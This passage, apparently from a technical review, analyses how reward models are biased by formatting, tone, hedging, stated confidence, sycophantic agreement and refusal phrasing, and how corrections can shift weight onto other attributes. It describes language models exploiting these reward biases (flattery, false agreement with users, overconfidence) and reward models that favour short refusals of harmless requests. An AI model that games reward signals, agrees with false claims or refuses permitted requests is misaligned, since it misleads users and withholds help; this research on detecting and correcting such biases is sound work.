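On how-to prompts, the list version's lead of 2.30 is large. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it gives a probability of about 0.91 that the list is preferred. That preference may be justified, since someone who asks how to unclog a drain probably wants numbered steps. Wang and colleagues did not ask people about these pairs, but in the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people liked lists as much as the reward models did.

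The average of 0.02 on the broad mixture could also hide large effects that cancel out. If a fifth of those prompts were how-to requests with an effect of +2.30, lists would have to lower the score by 0.55 on the remaining prompts to produce the same average. The reward model could then be scoring lists correctly in both groups, or too high in one and too low in the other, and we couldn't tell which from the average alone.

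Structure should therefore vary by prompt type in both the audit and the added pairs. For lists, a developer could sort prompts into requests for steps, requests for explanation and casual conversation, collect human votes for each type, and use those votes to choose the preferred version in the added pairs.

Bold is a better candidate for a simple correction. Skywork-V2-8B scores responses with bold higher on both sets of prompts, and the edit leaves every word unchanged, so a tie label is natural when the emphasis serves no purpose. A human baseline from controlled pairs is missing. Zhang and colleagues report that preferred responses in Chatbot Arena contain bold text more often, but those responses are also longer (192 words against 160).

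This model already penalizes links and italics on the broad mixture, so there is no reason to add pairs that penalize them. The penalty for links could be correct, since a model told to add a link may well have to invent the address.

### What two inference-time corrections add

Two recent methods change a reward model's internal activity while it scores a response, without training it on new pairs. These methods also require choosing which formatting attributes to correct.

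Shinoda and colleagues chose five attributes for their method, CIRM: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap between prompt and response, exclamation marks and bold text. Earlier work or their own experiments had shown that models exploit these attributes. Simple code can measure all five, which matters because CIRM looks for neurons whose activity rises or falls with each measurement and fixes those neurons at their median values. Shinoda and colleagues left lists for future work, although the other evidence suggests that lists matter more than paragraph breaks.

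To see which corrections mattered, they left out one at a time, labeled preference data with FsfairX, and trained Llama-3-8B on it. AlpacaEval compares the trained model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, and MT-Bench rates the trained model's responses from 1 to 10.

| Corrections used | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 39.5% | 51.2% | 7.62 |
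| Without length | 37.1% | 49.8% | 7.81 |
| Without paragraph breaks | 38.2% | 50.9% | 7.53 |
| Without word overlap | 40.0% | 50.2% | 7.54 |
| Without exclamation marks | 37.1% | 50.2% | 7.56 |
| Without bold | 38.4% | 50.1% | 7.29 |

On the length-adjusted measure, leaving out length or exclamation marks lowers the score most, by about 2.4 points. On MT-Bench, leaving out bold lowers the score most, and leaving out length raises it. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so its margin of error is roughly 3 points, and these differences do not justify ranking the attributes. There is also little sign that CIRM debiased this reward model. The longer response won in 63.2% of the pairs that FsfairX labeled without CIRM and 63.4% with it, and the figures for exclamation marks and bold rose by about a point.

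CIRM did change the labels of a second reward model, GRM. The response with more exclamation marks won in 67.6% of pairs before the correction and 61.9% after it, while the figure for bold barely changed (65.3% to 65.0%). For paragraph breaks, the figure fell from 55.9% to 52.1%, but accuracy on pairs where the better response has fewer breaks also fell, from 90.7% to 89.6%. Shinoda and colleagues did not expect that drop and suggest that the corrections may interact. The evidence on paragraph breaks is too weak to justify including them in an augmentation set.

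Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, made a simpler choice and treated markdown as a single attribute. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in markdown and then produced plain versions by deleting only the markup. The researchers ran both versions through a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by

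score = (average rise in activity under markdown) / (variability of that rise)

after rescaling both quantities, and switched off the ten highest-ranked features during scoring. The researchers had not singled out any element in advance, but the top features respond to bold markers, list markers, headers and code blocks. This shows that the reward model registers all of these elements, but not how much each one adds to the score.

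Across six reward models, average accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench and fell by 5.1 on the easy part. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point when both responses had the same style. Most of the gain where formatting had favored the wrong answer was therefore offset by a loss where it had favored the right one. The gap between the two parts narrowed from about 42 points to 30. The length calibration that Shinoda and colleagues tested cut the gap for GRM from 41 points to under 3 and reversed it for FsfairX. Length therefore probably explains more of the style effect on RM-Bench than markdown does, although longer responses there may also contain more markup.

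Sun and colleagues also took the ten features they had found in one Skywork reward model and switched them off in five others. In the Tulu 3 reward model, this raised accuracy on the hard part from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered it from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy part and from 73.8% to 63.4% when styles matched. Switching off features chosen for Tulu itself caused much smaller losses. A formatting correction that suits one model may therefore not suit another at the same strength, even if both are built on the same Llama architecture.

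### Tone

Tone is easiest to define through edits, such as adding exclamation marks or emojis, opening with "Sure" or "Certainly", inserting polite phrases like "glad to help", or rewriting the whole answer in a warmer voice. The first three leave the content intact, but a warmer rewrite is likely to add encouragement and soften criticism, so it can change the length and substance and may turn into flattery.

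The main problem is the direction of the preference. Skywork-V2-8B penalizes exclamation marks, emojis and affirmative openers on both sets of prompts. On the broad mixture, emojis lower the score by 2.20, which implies a one in ten chance that the version with emojis is preferred. Pairs that put emojis in the rejected response would reinforce a penalty the model already applies. If people mind emojis less than the model does, the correction should reduce the penalty instead, but nobody has published a human baseline for these pairs.

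Other models have the opposite bias. Skywork-Critic, from the same developer, preferred the version with emojis in 97% of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues built, and GPT-4 Turbo did so in 87%. Preference labels from such judges could pass the bias on to a reward model. A developer cannot infer the direction of one model's bias from another's, even when both models come from the same company.

Counts in naturally occurring responses are also unreliable evidence of a reward model's preferences. In the data that FsfairX labeled for Shinoda and colleagues, the response with more exclamation marks won 52% of the time, which suggests almost no preference. In the controlled pairs of Zhang and colleagues, FsfairX preferred the version with exclamation marks only 28.5% of the time. GRM's apparent preference for exclamation marks comes from the same kind of count, so it needs to be tested with rewrites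 before anyone corrects it.

A single "friendly tone" attribute would have the same problem as "confidence", because the effects of its parts can cancel out. Skywork-V2-8B rewards "Hope this helps!" at the end of an answer about Python but penalizes an affirmative opener.

The published evidence on politeness and warmth is thin. In the most direct test, Sun and colleagues took 200 pairs of math and coding answers and had GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. A Skywork reward model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off features linked to politeness brought it back to 66.0%. The fall is a net loss of only nine correct judgments in one reward model, but it suggests that a polite phrase can outweigh correctness when the scores are close.

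*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined preference data instead of a reward model. Polite phrases were almost equally common in chosen and rejected responses, but the chosen ones expressed slightly more joy and affection and slightly less anger. This small difference may exist only because hostile answers are worse. Neither work measured how a reward model's score changes when a rewrite makes an answer warmer and changes nothing else.

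The right level of warmth also depends on the user and the situation. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), which tests whether reward models can adapt to a user's values and preferences, includes a preference for warm, encouraging answers among those a user may have. Someone who has just lost a job may want warmth that would be out of place in an answer about tax law. Fein and colleagues studied a related attribute, the writing style of particular families of language models, and concluded that no simple global correction can work because the effect is entangled with content and depends on the prompt. A global correction for warmth would probably fail for the same reasons.

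One reason to at least monitor tone is that correcting for length can change it. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on preferences labeled by GRM, its answers contained 0.50 exclamation marks on average. The average rose to 0.66 with a length penalty on GRM's scores and to 0.62 with length calibration. The same corrections caused no rise with FsfairX, so the effect doesn't occur with every reward model.

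Most developers should therefore include tone in the audit but not in the first augmentation set. The exception is a stock closing such as "Hope this helps!", which a developer can delete to make a clean tied pair. Developers should vary emojis and exclamation marks only after collecting human votes on the prompts the product will receive, because without those votes they don't know whether to raise or lower the reward for these features.

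## Hedging, confidence, sycophantic agreement and refusal phrasing

Hedging, confidence, agreement with the user and refusal phrasing are harder to vary than length or formatting because a rewrite can easily change what the response claims or does. For example, deleting "probably" from an answer changes a claim in a way that deleting an emoji does not.

Each of these attributes also has narrower rewrites that change only the wording. In the examples below, the user asks for the capital of Australia and guesses Sydney, asks about exercise, or asks for a stranger's home address.

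| Attribute | Starting response | Rewrite that changes the wording | Rewrite that changes the substance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedging | "I think it might be Canberra." | "It might be Canberra, I think." | "It is Canberra." |
| Assertive tone | "Exercise improves sleep." | "Exercise definitely improves sleep." | "Exercise always improves sleep." |
| Numerical confidence | "Canberra. Confidence: 9 out of 10." | "Canberra. I'm 90% sure." | "Canberra. Confidence: 2 out of 10." |
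| Flattery and agreement | "The capital is Canberra." | "Good guess! The capital is Canberra." | "You're right, the capital is Sydney." |
| Refusal | "I can't look up her address." | "I'm sorry, but I can't look up her address." | "I can't look it up, but property records list owners by name." |

One way to tell the two kinds apart is to check whether readers act differently. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people hard questions about capital cities and showed them only the opening of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's". The participants could rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time whether its opening was plain or emphatic ("I'm certain it's"), but only about 10% of the time when it was hedged. For these readers, adding "I'm certain" was close to a pure change of wording, while adding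 a hedge changed whether they relied on the reply.

### Hedging words

Zhou and colleagues also scored such openings with a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these averages give the plain opening a 0.96 probability of beating the emphatic one, and the emphatic one a 0.94 probability of beating the hedged one. This reward model penalizes both hedging and emphasis, so an audit needs to measure them separately. The gaps may be smaller for complete responses, because these openings stopped before the answer.

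The bias in the training data was much weaker. In the four preference datasets behind this reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen responses and 5.02% of rejected ones, an odds ratio of about 0.89. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty.

However, hedged answers may also be worse. When the researchers prompted nine language models with multiple-choice questions, answers with hedges were correct 32% of the time, and answers with emphatic phrases were correct 53% of the time. A reward model that penalizes hedging may be using it as a rough sign of error. Removing the penalty could reduce accuracy somewhat unless the model has a better way to detect mistakes.

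In a more controlled audit, Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models on four question-answering benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school math), MMLU (academic subjects), PlausibleQA (questions with plausible wrong answers) and BIG-Bench (varied reasoning tasks). Each answer came in a direct form, "The answer is 12", and a hedged form, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". The DeBERTa-based reward model is the same OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues used.

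They also tested a correction that edits the trained model without adding training pairs. For each reward model, they computed the average difference between its internal states for hedged and direct answers. During scoring, they removed the component of each new internal state along this difference.

The first results column below shows how many percentage points of accuracy a reward model loses when only the correct answer is hedged. The other two show unweighted averages over the four benchmarks, before and after the edit. The last column covers only questions where the reward model ranks the two direct answers correctly.

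| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Direct right answer beats hedged right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 34% → 46% | 70% → 59% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | 5% → 60% | 99% → 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 13% → 64% | 97% → 68% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 22.6 | 26% → 70% | 95% → 72% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 27.1 | 5% → 60% | 98% → 65% |

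Before the edit, the four newer models usually preferred the direct version, whether the answer was right or wrong. The loss in accuracy averaged 22.6 points. The AllenAI model was the one clear exception, preferring the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time on PlausibleQA. DeBERTa had the smallest penalty of the five models, despite its large gaps in the earlier test, so the measured size of the bias depends heavily on the text.

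The edit removed the overall penalty and revealed some sensitivity to correctness. Four of the five models then preferred hedged wrong answers to direct wrong ones. All five still preferred direct right answers to hedged ones, but much less reliably than before. Skywork-Llama, for example, now scores the hedged version of a right answer higher about a third of the time.

The edit left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 unchanged at 70.1%, but it changed which response a reward model preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses 3.29 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.40 for the others. The effect is therefore not limited to one stock phrase before a short answer, but it is modest in ordinary prose.

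### Why hedging pairs should depend on correctness

A uniform penalty on hedging cannot produce the ranking that Fein and colleagues propose, from direct correct answers at the top to direct incorrect ones at the bottom. The score needs a term that depends on hedging and correctness together:

score = q·c + h·u + k·c·u

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and u is 1 for a hedged answer, and each is 0 otherwise. The full ranking holds when h is positive and k lies between −q and −h. With q = 3, h = 0.5 and k = −1, a direct correct answer scores 3, a hedged correct one 2.5, a hedged incorrect one 0.5 and a direct incorrect one 0.

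To teach a model when to hedge, a developer can take questions with known answers and write a correct and an incorrect response to each, then write a direct and a hedged version of each response. The developer marks the direct version as preferred when the response is correct and the hedged version when it is incorrect. This method only works for material that someone can check, such as math, code and factual questions.

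The method also relies on the reward model being able to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Where it cannot, it can learn only how often direct versions win overall. If 80% of the answers in the added pairs are correct, the best constant gap is log(0.8/0.2), so direct versions score about 1.4 points higher on those questions. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the gap is zero. Equal numbers seem the safer default because they avoid generally rewarding the language model for sounding confident when the reward model cannot tell whether an answer is correct.

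The pairs should also use many different hedges, since training on a single phrase may mostly teach the reward model about that phrase. Zhou and colleagues identified 105 hedging and 76 emphatic expressions in language models' output, which would make a good starting list. Emphatic phrases need their own pairs, and a tie is the natural label if "definitely" adds nothing to a correct plain statement.

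### Stated numerical confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest precedent for conditional pairs. It used prompts that asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and added random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) scores to responses from RewardBench. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even if the response was the rejected one in its original pair. When the rejected response had the high score and the chosen response had the low one, the reward models picked the rejected response much more often than they did without scores.

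To correct this, the researchers made four versions of each preference pair, with high and low confidence on both the chosen and the rejected response, and fine-tuned existing reward models on the loss

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

This is counterfactual augmentation in the strict sense, because each comparison uses two copies of the same response that differ only in stated confidence. Which copy is preferred depends on whether the original response was chosen or rejected.

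The loss also has a useful fallback when the reward model cannot tell good responses from bad ones. High confidence then adds the same amount d to the reward of both, so the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)) + log(1 + e^d), which is lowest at d = 0. The model would learn to ignore stated confidence rather than penalize it.

After fine-tuning, the reward model scored rejected responses higher when they stated low confidence, and its ranking of the original responses, which had no confidence scores, hardly changed. Leng and colleagues then used it to train language models. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B's calibration error was 6.44 points lower than after ordinary RLHF, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Using the same confidence prompts with the uncorrected reward model gave worse calibration,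 so the prompts alone do not explain the improvement.

Preference labels are a weak point because an annotator may choose a fluent but mistaken answer, and the added pair then rewards high confidence in a mistake. Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear score difference between the chosen and rejected responses, which removes close calls but does not check whether the chosen response is correct. A developer who has correctness labels should use those instead.

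There is also a problem with comparing only high and low scores, since nothing in the pairs favors a moderate one. Leng and colleagues' second method, which changes the reward calculation instead of adding pairs, makes this incentive easy to see. It changes the reward by

2 × (score of the response − running average of scores) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model that expects its response to score slightly above average earns most by claiming full confidence, and one that expects to score slightly below average earns most by claiming none. Calibration improved in the experiments anyway, but stronger optimization could push stated confidence toward the extremes.

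A developer could reduce this incentive by adding pairs with moderate confidence scores. If the language model answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time, the version that states "6 out of 10" should be preferred to versions that state 2 or 9. Numerical confidence appears to be needed in the augmentation set only if users will see it.

Fein and colleagues adapted the audit to three labels, "low", "medium" and "high". They checked which label the reward model scored highest on an answer, then correlated that choice with whether the model had picked the correct answer. A higher correlation means the reward model favors confidence where it is justified. They also edited the trained model, again without new pairs, by removing the internal directions associated with the labels. They tried different strengths, where 1.0 is full removal.

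| Reward model | Original | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1.0 | Strength 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen model but cut it by more than half for both Llama models. The Llama models' preference for high confidence evidently contained useful information about correctness. A developer who adds pairs should likewise measure this correlation during training and stop before it falls, even if some preference for high confidence remains.

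### Flattery, true agreement and false agreement

"Sycophancy" covers at least three behaviors that need different labels: praising the user or the question, agreeing with a true claim, and agreeing with a false one. Agreeing with a true claim is correct, so pairs that penalize agreement regardless of whether the claim is true would penalize some correct answers.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* traced sycophancy partly to human preference data, in which annotators were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on questions with known answers. They added a guess to each question, in the form "I think the answer is...", and checked whether the reward model scored the guessed answer highest. The table includes only questions that the reward model answered correctly without a guess.

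| Reward model | Sides with a correct guess | Sides with an incorrect guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 89.3% | 30.8% |

Ideally the first column would be 100% and the second 0%. When the user guessed wrong, even the best model abandoned an answer it had ranked first in almost a quarter of cases. The gap between the columns indicates how much a model's agreement depends on whether the user is right. It is 72 points for the larger Skywork-Qwen model, 41 for the AllenAI model and slightly negative for DeBERTa.

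The AllenAI model shows why a developer needs both columns. It agreed with nearly every correct guess, so it would have looked almost perfect in an audit that tested only true claims.

Removing agreement as a single direction in the reward model's internal state, as the researchers had done for hedging, worked badly. Harmful agreement was agreement with incorrect guesses on questions the reward model could answer, and helpful agreement was agreement with correct guesses on questions it had got wrong. With the five models and four benchmarks weighted equally, harmful agreement fell by an average of about 6 percentage points, while helpful agreement fell by about 24. For the AllenAI model on GSM8K, harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

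Fein and colleagues conclude that these models represent agreement along with useful signals, so a simple linear edit cannot separate them. Counterfactual pairs might do better because they can change how the model combines agreement with correctness. But pairs that all penalize agreement would push the model in the same direction as the failed edit.

A balanced design avoids this by keeping the two responses fixed and changing the user's guess.

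| User's message | "The capital is Canberra." | "The capital is Sydney." |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Canberra." | Wins, and agrees with the user | Loses |
| "What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Sydney." | Wins | Loses, and agrees with the user |

The correct response is preferred in both pairs, while the agreeing response is preferred in only one. In a weighted-sum model, the loss over the two pairs is lowest when agreement itself has zero weight. Fein and colleagues used prompts like these to measure sycophancy, not for training, so the effect of this design on a neural reward model is untested.

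Including equal numbers of right and wrong guesses also discourages the reward model from siding with the user when that would be reasonable, such as when the model cannot answer a question and users who offer a guess are usually right. A developer can preserve some of this deference by including more correct guesses, but that would also make the reward model more likely to accept false ones. For a medical or legal product, where a confirmed mistake can do serious harm, equal numbers are probably better.

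Flattery is easier to isolate because a phrase like "What a great question!" makes no claim about the subject, so code or a language model can delete it without changing the rest of the answer. Developers can label the resulting pairs, with and without praise, as ties, or mildly prefer the version without praise if they consider flattery harmful. The pairs should include answers that correct the user as well as answers that agree. Otherwise praise and agreement will occur together, and the reward model may treat them as one attribute.

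### Where human votes are a poor target

In the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people preferred agreeable responses even more often than the reward models did. This disqualifies the human baseline for factual claims, where correctness is a better standard and should decide the pairs. For example, a response that correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital should be preferred over one that agrees with a user that it is Sydney, even if most people like the agreeable response more.

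Sycophantic agreement is harder to judge when the user states an opinion. If a user calls modern art lazy, there is no answer key for whether the response should agree. Votes can show whether people find a response rude, dull or evasive, but voters see only one exchange, so they cannot report whether months of agreement from a language model would leave them better informed. A written policy could, for example, require a response to give the strongest case on both sides, and people could then judge pairs of responses against it.

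Hedging raises a similar concern, and there is some evidence about its consequences. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of the capital-city game and told them the outcome of their decision after each round. Participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on an incorrect answer and got nothing for looking the answer up. Each version of the game had 25 participants, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove careless players.

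Participants made the right decision 97% of the time with an agent whose hedges matched its accuracy. A second agent gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and then behaved well. Participants scored 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the last 30. A third agent hedged five correct answers early on. Participants scored lower with it at first, at 66%, but then recovered to 98%.

A few overconfident errors did lasting damage in this game, while needless hedges did not. The groups were small and the task was artificial, so the exact figures matter less than the difference in recovery. That difference suggests that a developer who is unsure how strongly to reward direct answers should err toward hedging, at least for users who return often. Ordinary preference votes would not capture this, because annotators comparing two responses don't see the later rounds or the consequences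 of a wrong decision.

Developers should still collect votes on agreement and hedging. If annotators strongly prefer agreeable or confident responses, the next batch of preference data will probably contain the same bias, and the added pairs will have to counteract it. Developers can use the votes to help decide how many pairs to add, but should use correctness or a written policy to decide which response wins.

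### Refusing and how the refusal sounds

A refusal combines a decision not to help with a style, which includes any apology, lecture, explanation or offer of other help. Of these, only the apology is purely wording. A lecture judges the user, an explanation adds information, and an offer can make the refusal much more useful.

| Part added to "I can't look up her address." | Example | What changes |
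| --- | --- | --- |
| Apology | "I'm sorry." | Politeness |
| Lecture | "You should respect other people's privacy." | Implies that the user meant harm |
| Explanation | "Sharing it could put her at risk." | Gives a reason |
| Offer of help | "I can help you write a message to a mutual friend." | Gives the user something to do |

Penalizing all four parts together as "refusal phrasing" would favor a curt refusal over a helpful one. A developer should therefore test each part separately, on prompts where refusing is clearly right.

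Ravuru and Srivastava report the strongest published correlation for refusals. They found 61 significant patterns in the Safety subset of RewardBench 2, and the table shows six of them. The last column is the share of responses matching the pattern that fall on the side named in the second column.

| Pattern | More common among | Odds ratio | Share on that side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt about personal information and a refusal phrase | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
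| Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Opening with an apology or refusal | Chosen | 15.6 | 78% |
| Words such as "cannot" and "unable" | Chosen | 10.2 | 67% |
| Numbers in the response | Rejected | 2.4 | 82% |
| Eight or more line breaks | Rejected | 2.0 | 82% |

In their main text, Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the odds ratio of 161 to apologetic refusals. In their full list, it belongs to refusal phrases in reply to prompts about personal information, and apologetic words alone have an odds ratio of 25.5. Both patterns favor the chosen response. The exact value of 161 also means little. If no rejected response matches a pattern, the odds ratio is infinite unless the calculation adds a small number to the empty cell. With that addition, the result depends on the number added and the sample size.

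These patterns probably reflect the decision to refuse more than the apology. On prompts that call for a refusal, the right response often contains "sorry" and "can't", while a response that complies is more likely to contain steps and figures. That would also explain why numbers and line breaks are more common among rejected responses. Testing for a preference for apologies would require pairs of refusals that differ only in the apology, which Ravuru and Srivastava did not make.

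Suppose a developer takes the correlation as evidence of a bias, follows the recipe described earlier, and has a language model add "apologetic refusal phrasing" to the rejected response. If the prompt is harmful and the rejected response complies, the rewrite may turn that response into a refusal. If the chosen response is a careful answer that still gives some help, the new pair ranks partial compliance above refusal. Training on enough such pairs could weaken warranted refusals.

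The danger remains even if every rewrite is clean, because the reward model may distinguish refusals mainly by their apologies. Two reward models might both score an apologetic refusal 3.5 points above a harmful answer, and so rank the refusal first with a probability of about 0.97. Refusing might account for 3 of those points in the first model but only 0.5 in the second, with the apology accounting for the rest. If training removes the reward for apologizing, the probability falls to 0.95 for the first model and 0.62 for the second.

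Neither Ravuru and Srivastava nor Fein and colleagues tested whether penalizing refusal wording weakens warranted refusals. To check for this risk before training, a developer can collect harmful prompts, remove the apologies from good refusals, and have the reward model compare these blunt refusals with responses that comply. If the blunt refusals still score much higher, tied pairs of apologetic and blunt refusals are reasonably safe to try. If the margin nearly disappears, the developer should first train the reward model on pairs in which blunt refusals beat harmful answers, and keep apology out of the augmentation set until that training has worked.

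The same check should include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a stubborn computer process. The helpful answer should score higher than both the blunt and the apologetic refusal. If a reward model favors refusals on these prompts, the problem is when it favors refusing, and changing how refusals are worded will not fix it.

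## What happens to attributes left out of the augmentation set

A developer who varies length and jargon leaves out dozens of other attributes. Through refitting or optimization, the correction can still change how often these attributes appear in the responses of a language model trained on the new scores.

If added pairs stop the reward model from using length to predict preference labels, refitting may make it put more weight on another attribute that also predicts them, such as list structure. During optimization, the language model may also start to write more confidently once long responses no longer earn higher scores, even though the reward model's weight on confidence hasn't changed. Rewrite tests on the reward model can detect the effect of refitting, but not a change that occurs only in the language model's behavior.

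Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for a correction that moves optimization onto a correlated attribute without improving true quality. If quality improves despite the shift, they call the result a contaminated success.

### How refitting changes the other weights

Least squares gives a simple illustration. It picks the weights that minimize the average squared error in predicting the label, which makes the arithmetic easier than with the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose that length and list structure each have a correlation of 0.4 with the label. Every variable is a difference within a preference pair, standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is the correlation between the two attributes, the weights satisfy

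w(length) + ρ · w(lists) = 0.4

ρ · w(length) + w(lists) = 0.4

If training forces the weight on length to zero, the lower equation gives a weight of 0.4 on lists for any value of ρ, although the weight on lists before the correction depends on ρ.

| Correlation between length and lists | Each weight before | Weight on lists after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.400 | +0.133 |
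| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.800 | 0.400 | −0.400 |

If length and lists are positively correlated, they explain some of the same labels, so the weight on lists grows to cover part of what length used to explain. If they are negatively correlated, long responses tend to lack lists, and each attribute masks part of the other's effect. The model then needs large weights on both, and the weight on lists shrinks once length is no longer used.

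In each case, the change in the weight on lists equals the correlation between lists and length, ρ, times the weight removed from length. This also holds when training overcorrects. If ρ is 0.5 and training pushes the weight on length down to −0.267, the weight on lists rises to 0.533, twice its original value.

With more than two attributes, removing the weight on length changes each remaining attribute's weight by the removed weight times that attribute's coefficient in a regression of length on all the remaining attributes. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Before training, a developer can run this regression on the preference pairs, using word counts and list counts, to see which left-out attributes are likely to gain weight.

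Some of this shift in weight is desirable. If quality correlates positively with length, reducing the reward model's weight on length also tends to increase its weight on quality, which is the purpose of the correction. But a model that represents quality poorly will rely more on other stylistic attributes to predict the labels.

The amount of refitting should also depend on the rest of the training data. In a weighted-sum model, a strict counterfactual pair for length cannot directly change the weight on lists, but ordinary preference pairs can. If the preferred responses in those ordinary pairs often have lists, and the model can no longer use length to predict the preferences, the weight on lists increases. There should therefore be more refitting with a half-and-half mixture of added and ordinary pairs, as in *RewardExplainer*, than with a short round of fine-tuning on strict counterfactual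 pairs alone.

### Precedents in classifiers and reward models

Researchers found this problem in supervised learning before they studied it in reward models. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that counterfactual data can keep a text classifier from learning useful features that the rewrites do not vary, and can strengthen spurious correlations already in the data. They attributed this to the narrow range of features that the rewrites changed.

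Li and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in image classifiers. According to Lamparth and colleagues, training against one labeled shortcut made the classifiers rely more on a second, unlabeled shortcut than ordinary training did. The accuracy gap for images with neither shortcut also shrank, so the correction looked successful by that measure.

The evidence for refitting is less direct in reward models. One possible case is the OffsetBias model's stronger preference for lists, described earlier. Lamparth and colleagues report a larger shift in an experiment with "patterning", a method that changes how much each existing pair counts in training without adding new ones. After a Gemma 2 reward model was retrained on Skywork pairs weighted by their estimated effect on RM-Bench, its accuracy on an easy safety subset fell by 44 points.

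The researchers traced this fall to pairs in which a long, compliant response had beaten a short refusal. The new weighting made these pairs count for less, and the reward model shifted toward short refusals of harmless requests. A correction for length could cause the same shift if refusals are usually the shorter responses in the data. The developer can reduce that risk by building pairs that differ in length but in which both versions answer the question or both refuse.

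### How optimization changes an attribute whose weight stays the same

In RLHF, developers usually maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting language model. A coefficient, β, sets the size of the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues work out the result for a simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of attributes and these attributes follow a normal distribution in the starting model's responses. With length and confidence as the two attributes, training changes average confidence by

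[w(confidence) · variance(confidence) + w(length) · covariance(length, confidence)] / β

The covariance term is a side effect of rewarding length. If longer responses tend to hedge more, the covariance is negative, and rewarding length lowers confidence. Removing that reward then raises confidence, even though the weight on confidence hasn't changed. If longer responses tend to be more confident, removing the reward lowers confidence instead.

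This happens when a developer subtracts a length term from a finished reward model's score. Lamparth and colleagues show that subtracting the best linear estimate of length's contribution leaves the weights on the other attributes unchanged, at least on the data used for the estimate. Refitting changes those weights too, which can offset the side effect.

For the least-squares example, the table gives the average change in the left-out attribute after a language model trains on each version of the scores, with β and both variances set to 1.

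| Correlation between the attributes | Original scores | Length subtracted afterwards | Refitted without length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

When the correlation is negative, subtraction doubles the change in the left-out attribute. Refitting keeps that change exactly the same, because the weight on the attribute falls just enough to offset the missing restraint.

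The cancellation is exact only if the two attributes have the same correlation in the preference pairs as in the language model's own responses. If the correlation is 0.5 in the pairs and −0.5 in the responses, the original scores raise the left-out attribute by 0.13 and the refitted scores raise it by 0.40. A left-out attribute is therefore most likely to increase when it correlates with length in the preference data but tends to be absent from the language model's longer responses. A developer can measure both correlations before choosing the augmentation set. Real reward models and language models are much more complex than this, so the calculation is better for identifying attributes to watch than for predicting how much they will change.

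### A length penalty that made a language model less accurate

The clearest experiment on optimization used a length penalty rather than counterfactual augmentation. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a frozen 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, and replaced the reward with

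reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

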